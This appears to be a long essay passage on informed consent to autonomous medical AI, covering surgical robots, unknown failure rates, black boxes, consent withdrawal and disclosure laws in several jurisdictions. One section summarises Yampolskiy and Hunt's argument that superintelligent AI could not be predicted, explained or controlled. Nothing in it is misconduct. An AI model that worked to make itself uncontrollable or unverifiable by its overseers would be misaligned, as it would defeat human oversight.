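Sometimes the surgeon has no failure rate to give. The core information set for innovative surgery already includes telling patients that there are unknowns, but this is more useful to a patient if she also hears why the rate is unavailable. If the robot has never operated on a person, she could wait a year and let others go first. If the manufacturer has results and won't release them, she may suspect that they are bad. If the only results come from an older version or from much younger patients, the surgeon can give her those and explain the difference.

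Researchers sometimes finish a trial and never publish it, which is another reason a failure rate may be unknown. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes a May 2019 search of the American trial registry that found 316 AI trials, of which 62 were complete and only seven had published results. Far more trials have been published since, but a surgeon who finds none for his robot should still check whether someone has finished one without publishing it.

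*Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a device for incontinent patients in cancer and intensive care units, is a good model for reporting a short record. Where a complication never occurred, its researchers calculated the upper bound and wrote that this did not establish a true rate of zero. The cataract surgeon could do the same in ordinary words. With invented numbers, he might say:

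> "This version of the robot has made the opening in 300 people, and the membrane hasn't torn in any of them. That's encouraging, but 300 isn't many, and the membrane could still tear as often as 1 time in 100. When I do it by hand, it tears about 1 time in 200, so I can't tell you yet whether the robot is better or worse at this than I am. Your pupils are also smaller than most people's. That makes the operation harder for me, but I don't know how it affects the robot, because hardly any of those 300 people had small pupils."

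If the robot caused tears at the same rate as this surgeon, it would still have about a 22 per cent chance of making 300 openings without one, so he is right not to call it safer on that record.

### Whether a black box rules out consent

Engineers often cannot explain why a system trained on examples did one thing rather than another. Such a system is called a black box. Some people argue that this makes informed consent impossible, because a patient can't understand what she is agreeing to if neither the surgeon nor the manufacturer understands how the robot decides where to cut.

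Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, reject interpretability as the test. They would have hospitals judge an AI system by the risk of using it, then classify its use as standard, innovative or experimental, with closer oversight as the risk increases. The same reasoning applies to consent. A patient needs to understand the facts that matter to her decision, and these are mostly about what may happen to her. People validly agree to general anaesthesia although scientists can't fully explain how it causes unconsciousness, and to surgery although most surgeons couldn't explain how they judge the tension in a membrane by touch.

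This reply is convincing when the robot has a long record with patients like her, but weaker when the record is short, because knowing how a system works is one of the few ways to predict what it will do in an untried case. The camera robot, for example, uses only the current image and has no memory of where it has already looked, which helps explain why it sometimes failed to find or follow an instrument. A surgeon who knows this can guess when it will fail next without understanding the rest of the software. If nobody can explain even that much, he can infer very little from eight successes about a ninth patient who differs from the first eight. He should include this among the unknowns he discloses, but she can still accept them.

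The gallbladder robot's plain-language instructions help somewhat because a surgeon can read what it is about to do and step in, but they don't explain why it chose that movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot's planner also picked the right correction only 70 per cent of the time.

Allen and colleagues measure risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and by how unsure people are about both. Halving one's confidence doubles the risk, so a well-established 2 per cent chance of an injury gets the same score as a 1 per cent chance that people are only half confident about. That may suit a hospital that needs a single score, but a patient should hear the probability and the uncertainty separately, because she might accept the well-established 2 per cent risk and refuse the uncertain 1 per cent one.

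### What consent forms leave out

Even in research, where consent rules are stricter than in treatment, many consent forms leave out basic facts about the AI. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* (Su, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 consent forms for AI trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Fifty-eight per cent did not disclose what type of AI the trial involved or what it was for, compared with 30 per cent of the registry entries for the same trials. Some participants could therefore have learned more from the public registry than from the form they signed.

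Eighteen per cent of the forms did not mention risks, and a further 37 per cent stated that there were no additional ones. Only three forms mentioned operational or technical risks, where a reader would expect a warning that the system might fail. Only 14 per cent were both short enough to read in about ten minutes and written at or below a first-year college level, and the forms for riskier trials were no easier to read.

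These findings are less alarming than they would be for surgical robots, since Su and colleagues rated only three of the trials high-risk and more than half low-risk. The forms in the registry may also differ from the ones participants received, and staff may have explained more in person. But a researcher who explains the main risks only in conversation has no record of disclosing them.

Su and colleagues propose a checklist of minimum requirements, which a panel of three medical experts and one legal expert reviewed. It has five parts:

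- **The AI:** its type, its role, how autonomous it is, how the trial departs from standard care, and how participants will interact with it.
- **Risks and benefits:** clinical, privacy and algorithmic risks, as prominent as the benefits, along with what remains uncertain and how researchers will monitor it.
- **Readability:** no more than 15,000 characters, at a college reading level or below (about tenth grade for high-risk trials), with a visual aid that researchers have tested and, if feasible, an interactive version.
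- **Data:** what the researchers collect, who can see it, how long they keep it, what happens to it if the participant withdraws, and what legal protections apply.
- **Continuing consent:** updates if the system changes, several ways to ask questions, and staff who have learned to explain AI.

The requirements on uncertainty and updates are particularly useful for a system with a short record. The type of AI seems less important, because "deep learning" will mean nothing to most participants and won't help them judge their chances. More seriously, the checklist doesn't explicitly require a failure rate or the number of people it is based on. A researcher could satisfy it by writing that "the algorithm may make errors". A more useful statement, such as "Used on 300 people with no torn membranes, so the true rate could be up to 1 in 100", would use fewer than 100 characters of the 15,000-character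 limit.

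## When agreement to an autonomous system is valid

Suppose the cataract surgeon has properly explained which step the robot performs alone, how new the robot is, and how often he and the robot have each torn the membrane, and the patient has signed the form. Her agreement could still be invalid if she misunderstood him or had no real choice. Even valid agreement covers only certain acts and can be withdrawn, and some risks may be too high for anyone's consent to justify.

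### Relying on other people's understanding

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, notes that people can have information without understanding it, and that patients may misunderstand the consent process as well as the facts. For example, a patient might take the consent form for a list of hospital rules and not realise that she is free to refuse.

*Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* separates error, which is a false belief, from "suspending ignorance", in which a person knows that she doesn't know. A patient who thinks the robot never tears the membrane is in error. If she knows instead that nobody has measured how often it tears the membrane in eyes like hers, she is in suspending ignorance, and she can weigh that uncertainty when she chooses between the robot and surgery by hand. A patient in error can't weigh a danger she doesn't believe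 in, so the surgeon should correct false beliefs first.

Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous, although there may still be reason to offer people the facts. Even if that is right, some false beliefs void consent because they mean the person never agreed to what is done. A patient who thinks the surgeon will make the incision himself hasn't given the robot permission to make it, however autonomous her decision was.

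*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) compares medical decisions with buying a house. Besides talking to the estate agent, buyers look at websites, ask relatives who have bought homes and pay for legal advice. On this "scaffolded" account of autonomy, help from other people is part of what makes a decision autonomous. A patient who can't interpret an autonomous system's failure rate may therefore give valid consent by relying on a doctor or relative who can.

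They propose adding a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to this support. After a first talk with her doctor, the patient could question the model at home for as long as she liked. The model would then send the doctor a report of her concerns and apparent misunderstandings, which the doctor would discuss with her before confirming her consent. This might help a lot, because patients often hold back questions they think are too trivial for a doctor's time. But the robot's manufacturer shouldn't supply the chatbot, because it has a conflict of interest.

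The scaffolded account has a weakness when the technology is new. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson cite research in which people rated their own understanding of something higher when they believed they could consult experts who understood it. That confidence is harmless if the experts do understand. But when a robot has operated on eight people, the surgeon may know little more about it than the patient, who may feel well informed only because she assumes the surgeon is.

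### When there is no human alternative

A cancer patient can freely accept the only drug that works, so having only one option doesn't make a choice involuntary the way a threat does. It is harder to judge whether a choice is voluntary when somebody has removed or worsened the other options.

To tell whether our patient is being penalised for refusing the robot, it seems best to compare her position after refusing with what she was entitled to before the offer. Suppose the robot could treat her this month, but she would wait nine months for surgery by hand. If the delay exists because few surgeons still operate by hand, her choice is unpleasant, but nobody is threatening her. If the hospital moves everyone who declines the robot to the back of the queue, it is penalising refusal. A surcharge that covers the extra cost of a surgeon's time may be fair in a private clinic, but not in a public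 system that owes her the operation for free.

This test can miss a gradual change. If every hospital in a region stops training surgeons to make the opening by hand, each one can truthfully tell its patients that it has no alternative. Those patients may still consent validly to the robot, but their consent doesn't show that the hospitals were right to let the alternative disappear, because nobody asked them about that decision.

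*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* (2023) applies a stricter idea of freedom, taken from republican political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if they use it kindly. It argues that some black-box AI is compatible with consent as long as patients' decisions remain voluntary in this sense. By that standard, a patient whose only clinic can switch her to any software it likes is unfree, even if the software is excellent. A second option would help, as would rules limiting what the clinic can do.

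The hardest case is a place that never had a human service for AI to replace. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa that diagnose patients or decide who needs care, with no requirement that a clinician check the result before it is acted on. Tuberculosis programmes in Tanzania use CAD4TB to read chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce, because the software can run in remote places without an internet connection or a trained reader. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients aren't told that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human reading.

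They find similar gaps in Zambia, where clinics have used AI to screen for tuberculosis and diabetic eye disease, and in Ghana, where mobile phone companies run chatbots that ask people about their symptoms and recommend what to do. Some Ghanaians may rely mainly on the chatbot when deciding whether to see a doctor, and they may see nothing on the screen that tells them an AI is assessing them.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds because Brown and Yamoah relied on published studies and policy documents and did not interview patients or visit clinics. Their main point about Zambia is that the studies don't mention whether anyone informed the patients, but health workers may have done so without a researcher recording it. Still, it is telling that the studies reported so little about what patients knew when they measured the software's accuracy so carefully.

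Brown and Yamoah propose three principles, which they describe as hypotheses for others to test. The first is that patients should hear, in plain words in their own language, that a computer analysed their data and that they can ask for a human to review the result. Brown and Yamoah prefer having a health worker say this aloud to using a long form. The second is that every system must let a patient or clinician get that review before the result takes effect. The third is that patients should get an explanation of the result that they can follow.

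The first principle takes little effort to follow, and a shortage of care does not justify ignoring it. A villager who is told "a computer will read your X-ray, because we have no doctor here who can" may well agree. Her consent can be valid even though her only alternative is no X-ray, because the programme is making her an offer that she can refuse without being worse off than before.

The second principle is much harder to satisfy, since clinics adopted the software because they lacked reviewers. Suppose a programme screens 1,000 people a day, and a radiologist in the capital has time to read 50 of their X-rays. If 4 per cent of patients ask for a human reading, she can manage all 40. If 20 per cent ask, the backlog grows by 150 every day, and the promise of review soon has little value. A programme should therefore find out how many reviews it can provide before it promises them.

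Review on request also tends to miss the people who need it most. Someone with tuberculosis whom the software wrongly clears goes home reassured and has no reason to ask for a second opinion, whereas someone it wrongly flags goes on to further tests, which may reveal the mistake. In an early validation study in Tanzania, CAD4TB had an area under the curve of 0.84, which means that if you pick one person with tuberculosis and one without at random, the software will rate the first as more likely to have it 84 per cent of the time. A patient can't work out from this figure how likely her own all-clear is to be wrong, because that depends on where the programme sets the cut-off and how common the disease is. If the radiologist can read only 50 X-rays, some should probably be ones that the software has cleared, whether or not those patients asked for a review.

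### Consent to something that keeps changing

Asking for consent again after each material update works if software comes in numbered versions. But some systems keep learning while hospitals use them, so there may be no particular day when the old system became the new one.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) describes how systems that keep learning can change after launch. A system can suddenly lose an ability, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, or develop a new bias. Copies in different hospitals can also come to perform differently. Standard information about the robot may then be inadequate, and patients may need to hear about the particular copy that will treat them. A hospital could, for example, freeze its copy, test it every month, and have surgeons quote the latest results. If the hospital can't tell patients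 how its current copy performs, it is hard to see how they could give informed consent to its use.

Valid consent is harder to give when a person agrees once to a service that will act on her for years. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* calls this the problem of radical ignorance. If a system can change how it works, people can't know when they consent what they are agreeing to in the future. The paper points out that people face the same problem outside AI, even where their consent seems valid, and it bases its solution on institutions. For instance, a patient who joins a family doctor's practice can't know who will work there in ten years, but she can reasonably join because licensing bodies exclude incompetent doctors and she can leave whenever she likes. Her consent to a changing AI system could be valid for similar reasons, but only if somebody actually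 checks the system and she is free to leave.

### Changing her mind halfway through

Most cataract patients are awake during surgery, with the eye numbed, so our patient could tell the surgeon to stop. He would need to know whether she was withdrawing consent to the robot or to the whole operation. If she no longer wants the robot, he can halt it and finish the opening by hand. If she wants everything to stop, he should do only what is needed to make the eye safe, since he can't leave her with a half-made opening and a cloudy lens loose in her eye. He should have warned her before the surgery that after a certain point stopping would be more dangerous than finishing.

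A patient under general anaesthesia can't change her mind until she wakes up, but she can set conditions in advance, such as asking the surgeon to take over if he has to correct the robot more than once. Autonomous systems also create a new reason to plan ahead. An hour into her operation, the manufacturer might warn every hospital that the same version of the software has just injured someone elsewhere. She would have agreed on the basis of a safety record that is now out of date, and nobody could ask her again. If the surgeon can safely continue by hand, he should, because she has given him no reason to think she would accept the robot without that record.

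When a system acts by sending messages to other systems, stopping it after someone withdraws consent may not stop the others. The Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* gives an invented example in which you ask an AI assistant to arrange a repair visit for an elderly neighbour, who then changes her mind. You cancel, and the screen shows that the task has stopped, but the contractor already has a work order and an automatic reminder still goes out the next morning. Similarly, a pharmacy might still fill a prescription after the patient cancels an AI renewal. The system's operator therefore has to keep track of everyone it has contacted and pass the cancellation on to them.

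Sometimes nobody can fully undo what the consent allowed. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* uses the term "temporality problem" for consent that people can't meaningfully withdraw, with training data as the main example. If the hospital uses a video of our patient's operation to train the next version of the robot, she can later ask the hospital to delete the video, but the new version will already have learned from it. The hospital should tell her this before she agrees to the recording, and she should be able to refuse it and still have the operation.

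### Whether anyone can consent to the unpredictable

Disclosure assumes that there is something definite to disclose. An argument associated with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is that with advanced AI there isn't, so nobody can consent to it:

1. A person can give informed consent only if she knows what she is agreeing to.
2. Nobody can know this about a system whose behaviour no one can predict or explain.
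3. No one can predict or explain the behaviour of advanced AI.

Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt defend the third premise in an essay for the magazine Nautilus, which argues that humans could not control superintelligent AI. Today's systems are black boxes, so we can't explain their decisions. We also couldn't predict exactly what a superintelligent system would do, even if we knew its goals, because that would require us to be as intelligent as it is. And if we can neither explain nor predict its decisions, we can't verify our beliefs about it. Hunt and Yampolskiy accept that we might still have probabilistic confidence in such a system, but they think good odds without a guarantee are unacceptable when so much is at stake.

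*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) makes a related argument about existing systems. Someone who lets a company train an AI on her writing can't find out how her style will appear in later texts, because the engineers can't predict it either.

The usual reply is that people validly accept uncertain risks all the time, provided they have been told about the uncertainty. The philosopher Daniel Villiger defends a strong version of this reply, on which consent can be valid even when no amount of extra information would remove the ignorance (discussed in Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025, *Autonomy Under Ignorance*). The first people to receive any new treatment are in roughly this position. If their ignorance voided their consent, doctors would have to turn them away, and a rule meant to protect patients' choices would deny them this one. On this view, the first premise is too demanding, because a patient needs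 to know what she is permitting and what nobody knows about it, but not how it will turn out.

This reply succeeds for the cataract robot. No one can predict its every movement, but it has one task, surgeons know roughly what can go wrong, and the worst likely result is the loss of sight in one eye. Yampolskiy's own views allow for such machines. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he distinguishes general superintelligence from narrow tools, which he would like to see more of. He says engineers can test a narrow tool, such as one that books flights, for predictable mistakes like choosing a departure after the day you need to arrive.

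The reply is weaker when nobody can list the possible outcomes. A patient who is told "we don't know how often this happens" can still consider how bad it would be, but she has nothing to weigh if she is told "we don't know what might happen". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that AI predictions can make the second kind of uncertainty look like the first. A system may give someone a precise percentage for her chance of success on some path in life, which makes it easy to forget that the system can't predict what it will be like for her to become the person who lives that life, or whether she will still want the same things.

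Whether Yampolskiy's argument works depends on how far the consequences could spread. A person can agree to a gamble if she knows the worst outcome, even if nobody knows the odds. But if a system could act almost anywhere and do almost anything, it is unclear what she is accepting when she says "I accept the risk", and Yampolskiy's conclusion seems right. Such a system would also affect many people besides the one who agreed to it.

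### Risks that stay impermissible

*The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) argues that some risks are wrong to impose even on willing adults. Its example is a medical study that enrols ten healthy, well-informed volunteers, each of whom has a 50 per cent chance of dying, for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. Most research regulations set no upper limit on risk for adults who consent, but most review committees would reject this study.

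One common explanation is that studies like this would damage public trust in research. Segal and Wendler object that this would make such a study acceptable if the researchers kept it secret, or ran it while a war distracted the public. They think the limit comes from consent itself, which can't make every act permissible. If you agree to let someone spin the cylinder of a revolver, put it to your head and pull the trigger, it is still wrong for them to do it.

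Two principles may explain why consent sometimes can't make an act permissible. According to the Interest Principle, consent fails if we would be better off without the power to consent to the act. Because people make mistakes, the power to agree to Russian roulette would do far more harm than good to those who used it. According to the Respect Principle, consent fails if treating someone as able to agree to the act would be disrespectful, because respecting people includes taking their basic interests seriously as well as their choices.

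Neither principle limits people to choices that are good for them. Segal and Wendler reject such a limit because it would forbid even small sacrifices for others, as well as ordinary bad decisions. They think researchers may take kidney biopsies from consenting volunteers, for example, because the risk is comparable to that of donating a kidney, which we already allow. Their figures support this comparison only loosely. They put the risk of death at 0.03 to 0.06 per cent for donation and 0.0125 to 0.3 per cent for biopsy. The highest biopsy estimate is therefore five times the highest donation estimate, although the biopsy estimate comes from people who already had kidney disease.

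A libertarian would object to the Interest Principle that adults may do what they like with their own bodies, and that we may have a power even if we would be better off without it. The objection is fair, but it is hard to maintain when one considers the person holding the revolver, because the volunteer's freedom to risk her own life is different from another person's permission to endanger it for little reason. The theory's bigger problem is vagueness. Segal and Wendler criticise committees for relying on intuition, but they leave the exact limit to the judgment of reasonable people.

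They want to limit net risk, meaning risk that the possible benefit to the participant doesn't justify. Suppose an early version of the cataract robot tears the membrane in 1 operation in 20, while the surgeon does so in 1 in 200, and the robot offers the patient no advantage. If she volunteers anyway, she accepts an extra 4.5-percentage-point risk of a tear for the sake of future patients. Surgeons can usually deal with a torn membrane, so it may be permissible to let her volunteer. It would not be permissible if the robot blinded half the eyes it operated on, however keen she was.

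The same 1 in 20 risk could be well worth accepting for someone who would otherwise go blind because no surgeon is within reach. But then a hospital could make a worse robot look acceptable by getting rid of its surgeons. To prevent that, a review committee should compare the robot with both the care that is available and the care the patient ought to have been offered.

Short records are a problem here too, because eight successful operations are too few to show whether a robot is within the limit. If the failure could kill or blind someone, the committee should ask for more evidence from tests on tissue and animals before it lets anyone volunteer.

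### Faults that disclosure leaves in place

Suppose engineers discover that the robot misjudges the edge of small pupils. They could spend three months adding a check that prevents it from starting on such eyes, or the company could add a sentence to the consent form saying "Results may be less reliable in patients with small pupils." That sentence is true, and material to the patients it concerns, but it leaves each of them to deal with a fault the company could have fixed for everybody. A patient can't repair the software, so she can only avoid the fault by refusing the procedure.

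In their Bioethics Today editorial, Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London object to using disclosure in this way. They think a health system must establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before asking which of its uses should be up to patients. Patients can appropriately decide whether to use a depression-screening chatbot before a therapy appointment, if the chatbot works. If a doctor has credible reason to believe that a tool is faulty, a patient's agreement doesn't make it acceptable to use.

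They also criticise "front-door consent", in which patients accept a long list of conditions on arrival or go without care at that clinic. Few people read these forms, and those who do can't negotiate. If the form included a sentence about AI among the billing permissions, the clinic could claim that patients had agreed to the system, even though most wouldn't know they had.

Hospitals are often poorly placed to check AI systems for faults themselves. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* cites a 2025 survey in which only 8 per cent of healthcare organisations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal approval process before introducing AI. A hospital can't warn patients about software faults it can't find, and patients are even less able to find them.

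Developers need not remove every fault before anyone uses a system. Every operation carries some risk, and a tuberculosis programme that waited for perfect software would leave sick people undiagnosed. But patients should be deciding about the risks that remain after competent people have looked for faults and fixed the ones they reasonably could. Pozen and Levinson (2026) distinguish legal strategies that strengthen consent from those that accommodate its failure, and AI in medicine will need both. Better explanations and a real alternative strengthen consent, while safety rules that apply whatever the patient has signed accommodate its failure.

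Consent therefore can't replace testing the system before its first patient, repairing known faults, having a surgeon who can take over, or counting failures afterwards. A villager in Tanzania may understand that a computer will read her X-ray and willingly agree, but she still needs someone to check whether the software is sending people with tuberculosis home.

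## Notice, permission and refusal in current law

A law on medical AI can give patients any of four things:

- Notice: someone tells the patient that AI is in use.
- Permission: someone asks for her agreement and doesn't use the AI without it.
- Refusal: she can decline the AI or, in a stronger version, have a human do the job instead.
- Review: after the AI has decided, she can get a human to reconsider the decision.

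A law can require notice, permission, a human alternative or review without requiring the others. A clinic can notify patients with a sign in the waiting room without asking their permission. Another clinic may ask permission but have no human clinician available, so a patient who refuses goes home untreated. The value of review depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision. A doctor can renew a prescription the day after software wrongly declines to, but can't undo a robot's incision by reviewing it.

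Informed consent requires permission from someone who knows the material facts. A law that requires only notice, however detailed, therefore doesn't require consent.

### What patients know and want

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026. Sixteen per cent of American adults said that providers had used AI in their care, and 46 per cent didn't know. Only 22 per cent of those who said AI had been used thought they understood very or extremely well how their providers had used it.

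Doctors seem to use AI far more often than this. In the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of physicians had adopted at least one of the 17 uses listed. The American Medical Association's press release on the survey, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), reports that 81 per cent use AI in their practices, but the survey defines that figure as "any awareness or use". The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39 per cent), which patients would hardly notice. Only 17 per cent used AI to help with diagnosis.

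The gap between 81 and 16 per cent therefore exaggerates how much doctors keep from patients. A patient whose doctor read an AI summary of a drug trial last week could reasonably answer that nobody has used AI in her care. The 46 per cent are more worrying, because a patient can't refuse AI she doesn't know about. Her doctor may not have chosen it either. Ashoo cites federal data from 2024 in which 71 per cent of hospitals had predictive AI built into their electronic records.

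In the Pew survey, 72 per cent thought it very or extremely important that providers tell them about AI. About 81 per cent wanted to be told about its use in diagnosis, 64 per cent in ordering refills, and 56 per cent in scheduling. Fifty-three per cent felt they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63 per cent wanted more say, which could mean anything from a veto to a chance to comment.

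When the American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, they put clear liability rules first, patient consent requirements sixth and disclosure requirements last. Physicians don't necessarily oppose either requirement, since a rule can protect patients without making doctors any keener on AI.

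### Notice in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) covers clinics that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human, as BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains. The law has been in force since 1 January 2025. It exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

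AB 3030's notice requirement depends on who wrote the message, not on who made the medical decision. If software diagnoses eye disease and a nurse writes to the patient with the result, the clinic doesn't have to mention the software. The law doesn't cover surgical robots, because they send no messages. The exemption for messages a provider has reviewed sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read them. A doctor who approves 60 drafted replies in ten minutes has arguably reviewed them all, although she wouldn't meet the definition of meaningful review in Utah's draft bill.

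Texas has two laws that go further. Since 1 September 2025, Senate Bill 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI in diagnosis only if they review the records it generates and disclose its use to patients, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*. The law doesn't specify what the disclosure must contain or whether it must be in writing, according to an article in the National Law Review.

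House Bill 149, in force since 1 January 2026 as part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), requires providers to disclose AI used "in relation to" any health care service or treatment. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, without interface tricks that steer the reader, but it can be a link to a separate web page. Providers must make it by the date they first give the treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Read literally, this would let a surgeon wait until after a cataract operation to tell the patient about the robot, as long as it was the same day.

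It is also unclear what the surgeon would have to tell the patient. The required disclosure is that the person "is interacting with an artificial intelligence system", which fits a chatbot better than a surgical robot. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying where the patient interacts with AI. If lying still while a robot operates doesn't count as interacting, the surgeon might not have to tell her anything. Even if it does count, the surgeon would only have to give that one-sentence disclosure, without saying which step the robot performs, how new it is or how often it fails.

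Only the Texas attorney general, not patients, can sue under House Bill 149, and must first give the provider 60 days to cure the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have cured, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be cured. Failing to tell a patient about a robot before it operates on her presumably carries the higher penalty. If the robot injures her, she would still have to rely on the doctor's common-law duty to disclose material risks.

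Notice is still useful because a patient who hears about the AI can ask questions, bring a relative or find another surgeon. Ashoo quotes a proposal that Mello and colleagues made in JAMA, that the duty to notify patients should depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether they have a meaningful opportunity to act on the information. House Bill 149 requires the same disclosure whatever the risk, and neither Texas law gives patients any option they didn't already have.

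### Permission in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois adopted a much more demanding standard, but only for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines consent as a clear, affirmative act that communicates informed, voluntary and specific written agreement, which the client can revoke. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters doesn't count, and neither does closing a window on a screen or agreeing because of deception. This definition rules out the "front-door consent" that Spector-Bagdady and London criticise.

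Therapists need this consent only when they record or transcribe a session and use AI to help with work such as keeping notes. They must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI and for what specific purpose. The Act doesn't require consent for scheduling software.

Illinois allows AI to take notes with the client's permission, but consent cannot make autonomous therapy legal. A therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect their emotions, or generate treatment plans that the therapist hasn't reviewed and approved. The Act makes no exception for clients who agree, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. An adult who fully understands a therapy chatbot and prefers it to a human could fairly object that the state has taken the choice away from her.

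The Act's list of licensed professionals ends with any other professional whom the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation criticises this exemption in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On Gilly's reading, a psychiatric nurse needs a client's consent before an AI tool transcribes their session, but a psychiatrist doesn't. General practitioners are exempt too, although they often hear about patients' anxiety and prescribe psychiatric drugs. Gilly argues that the exemption can't be an oversight, because the legislature had already written the standard when it excluded physicians.

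One difficulty with this reading is that the Act also forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. If physicians don't count as licensed professionals, then psychiatrists can't lawfully offer psychotherapy in Illinois, which the legislature surely didn't intend. A court might avoid that result by reading the exemption more narrowly. But the Act doesn't clearly require physicians to get consent, so a patient couldn't safely assume that it does.

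Gilly also cites evidence that the content of a disclosure affects whether people consent. When patients learned what a note-taking tool was, where the audio went and which companies were involved, the share who consented fell from 81.6 to 55.3 per cent. If the groups were comparable, about a third of those who agreed after a vague description would have refused after a full one. This is a serious problem for notice laws that let providers decide what to disclose, because a provider who wants agreement has a reason to be vague. Gilly proposes five questions that a disclosure should answer, and finds that the rules in Illinois, Texas and California each leave at least one unanswered.

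### Refusal and review in Europe

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice treated this as a general prohibition on such decisions, so people are protected even if they never object.

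There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When the decision relies on health data, a contract isn't enough, and the organisation needs either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Suppose a clinic in Lyon photographs a woman's retina, and software alone decides that she doesn't need to see a specialist. Under the GDPR, the clinic must get her consent first unless a law authorises the automated decision. It must tell her that the decision is automated, give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely consequences. Her consent must be specific and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent isn't freely given if she can't refuse without detriment, so the clinic probably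 needs another way to examine patients who refuse.

If the patient gives explicit consent, the prohibition on automated decisions no longer applies and the software may decide alone, but she can still have a human intervene, give her own side and contest the result. Replacing the prohibition with a right to review is reasonable for a retinal screening result, which a specialist can check the following week, but it would be a poor arrangement for surgery.

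Article 22 may not cover the cataract robot. Its drafters had in mind decisions such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant online, and it is unclear whether a robot's choice of movements counts as a decision about the patient. The robot also may not be deciding alone if a surgeon supervises it. European data protection regulators disregard token human involvement, so the answer could depend on whether the surgeon can stop the robot in time.

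The credit score case may matter more for diagnosis. The court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender then draws strongly on. By the same reasoning, if software predicts an irregular heartbeat and doctors nearly always prescribe what it suggests, its output might count as an automated decision even though a doctor signs the prescription.

The EU's AI Act adds duties to notify and explain, but no right to refuse. For certain high-risk uses listed in the Act, including the triage of emergency patients, organisations must tell people when AI makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the AI's role. Surgical robots and diagnostic devices are generally high-risk under a different part of the Act, which these duties don't cover. The Act requires informed consent only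 for some real-world tests of high-risk systems. The duties to notify and explain were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

### What the Utah pilot requires

The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions, requires consent because it binds Doctronic to the company's own proposal. Under that proposal, patients "will consent to participate" and can request a human physician's review at any point in the renewal process, an option Doctronic must present clearly throughout. The agreement's main text only requires users to acknowledge that they have received certain disclosures, not to agree to anything.

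Formally, this gives patients notice, permission and a human alternative, but the agreement doesn't define consent. It requires some disclosures, which needn't mention whether a doctor will check the renewal, and doesn't list anything else patients must know before consenting. A single tick-box could meet the requirement, whereas under Illinois law that box wouldn't count as consent if it also covered unrelated terms. The proposal also includes a promise of access to human care "without barriers" but no price for the physician's review. When Doctronic applied, its video visits cost $39 and a renewal cost $4. A patient who had to pay the difference might choose the AI only because it was cheaper.

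Patients need to know that they can ask for a doctor, because otherwise a doctor may never see their renewal. After the first 1,250 patients, physicians will check only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. A doctor will see the others only if the patient asks or if the AI or a pharmacist refers them.

Consent alone didn't make the service legal. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter that, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy (2026), strongly recommended suspending the pilot. State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and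 OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and declined to suspend it.

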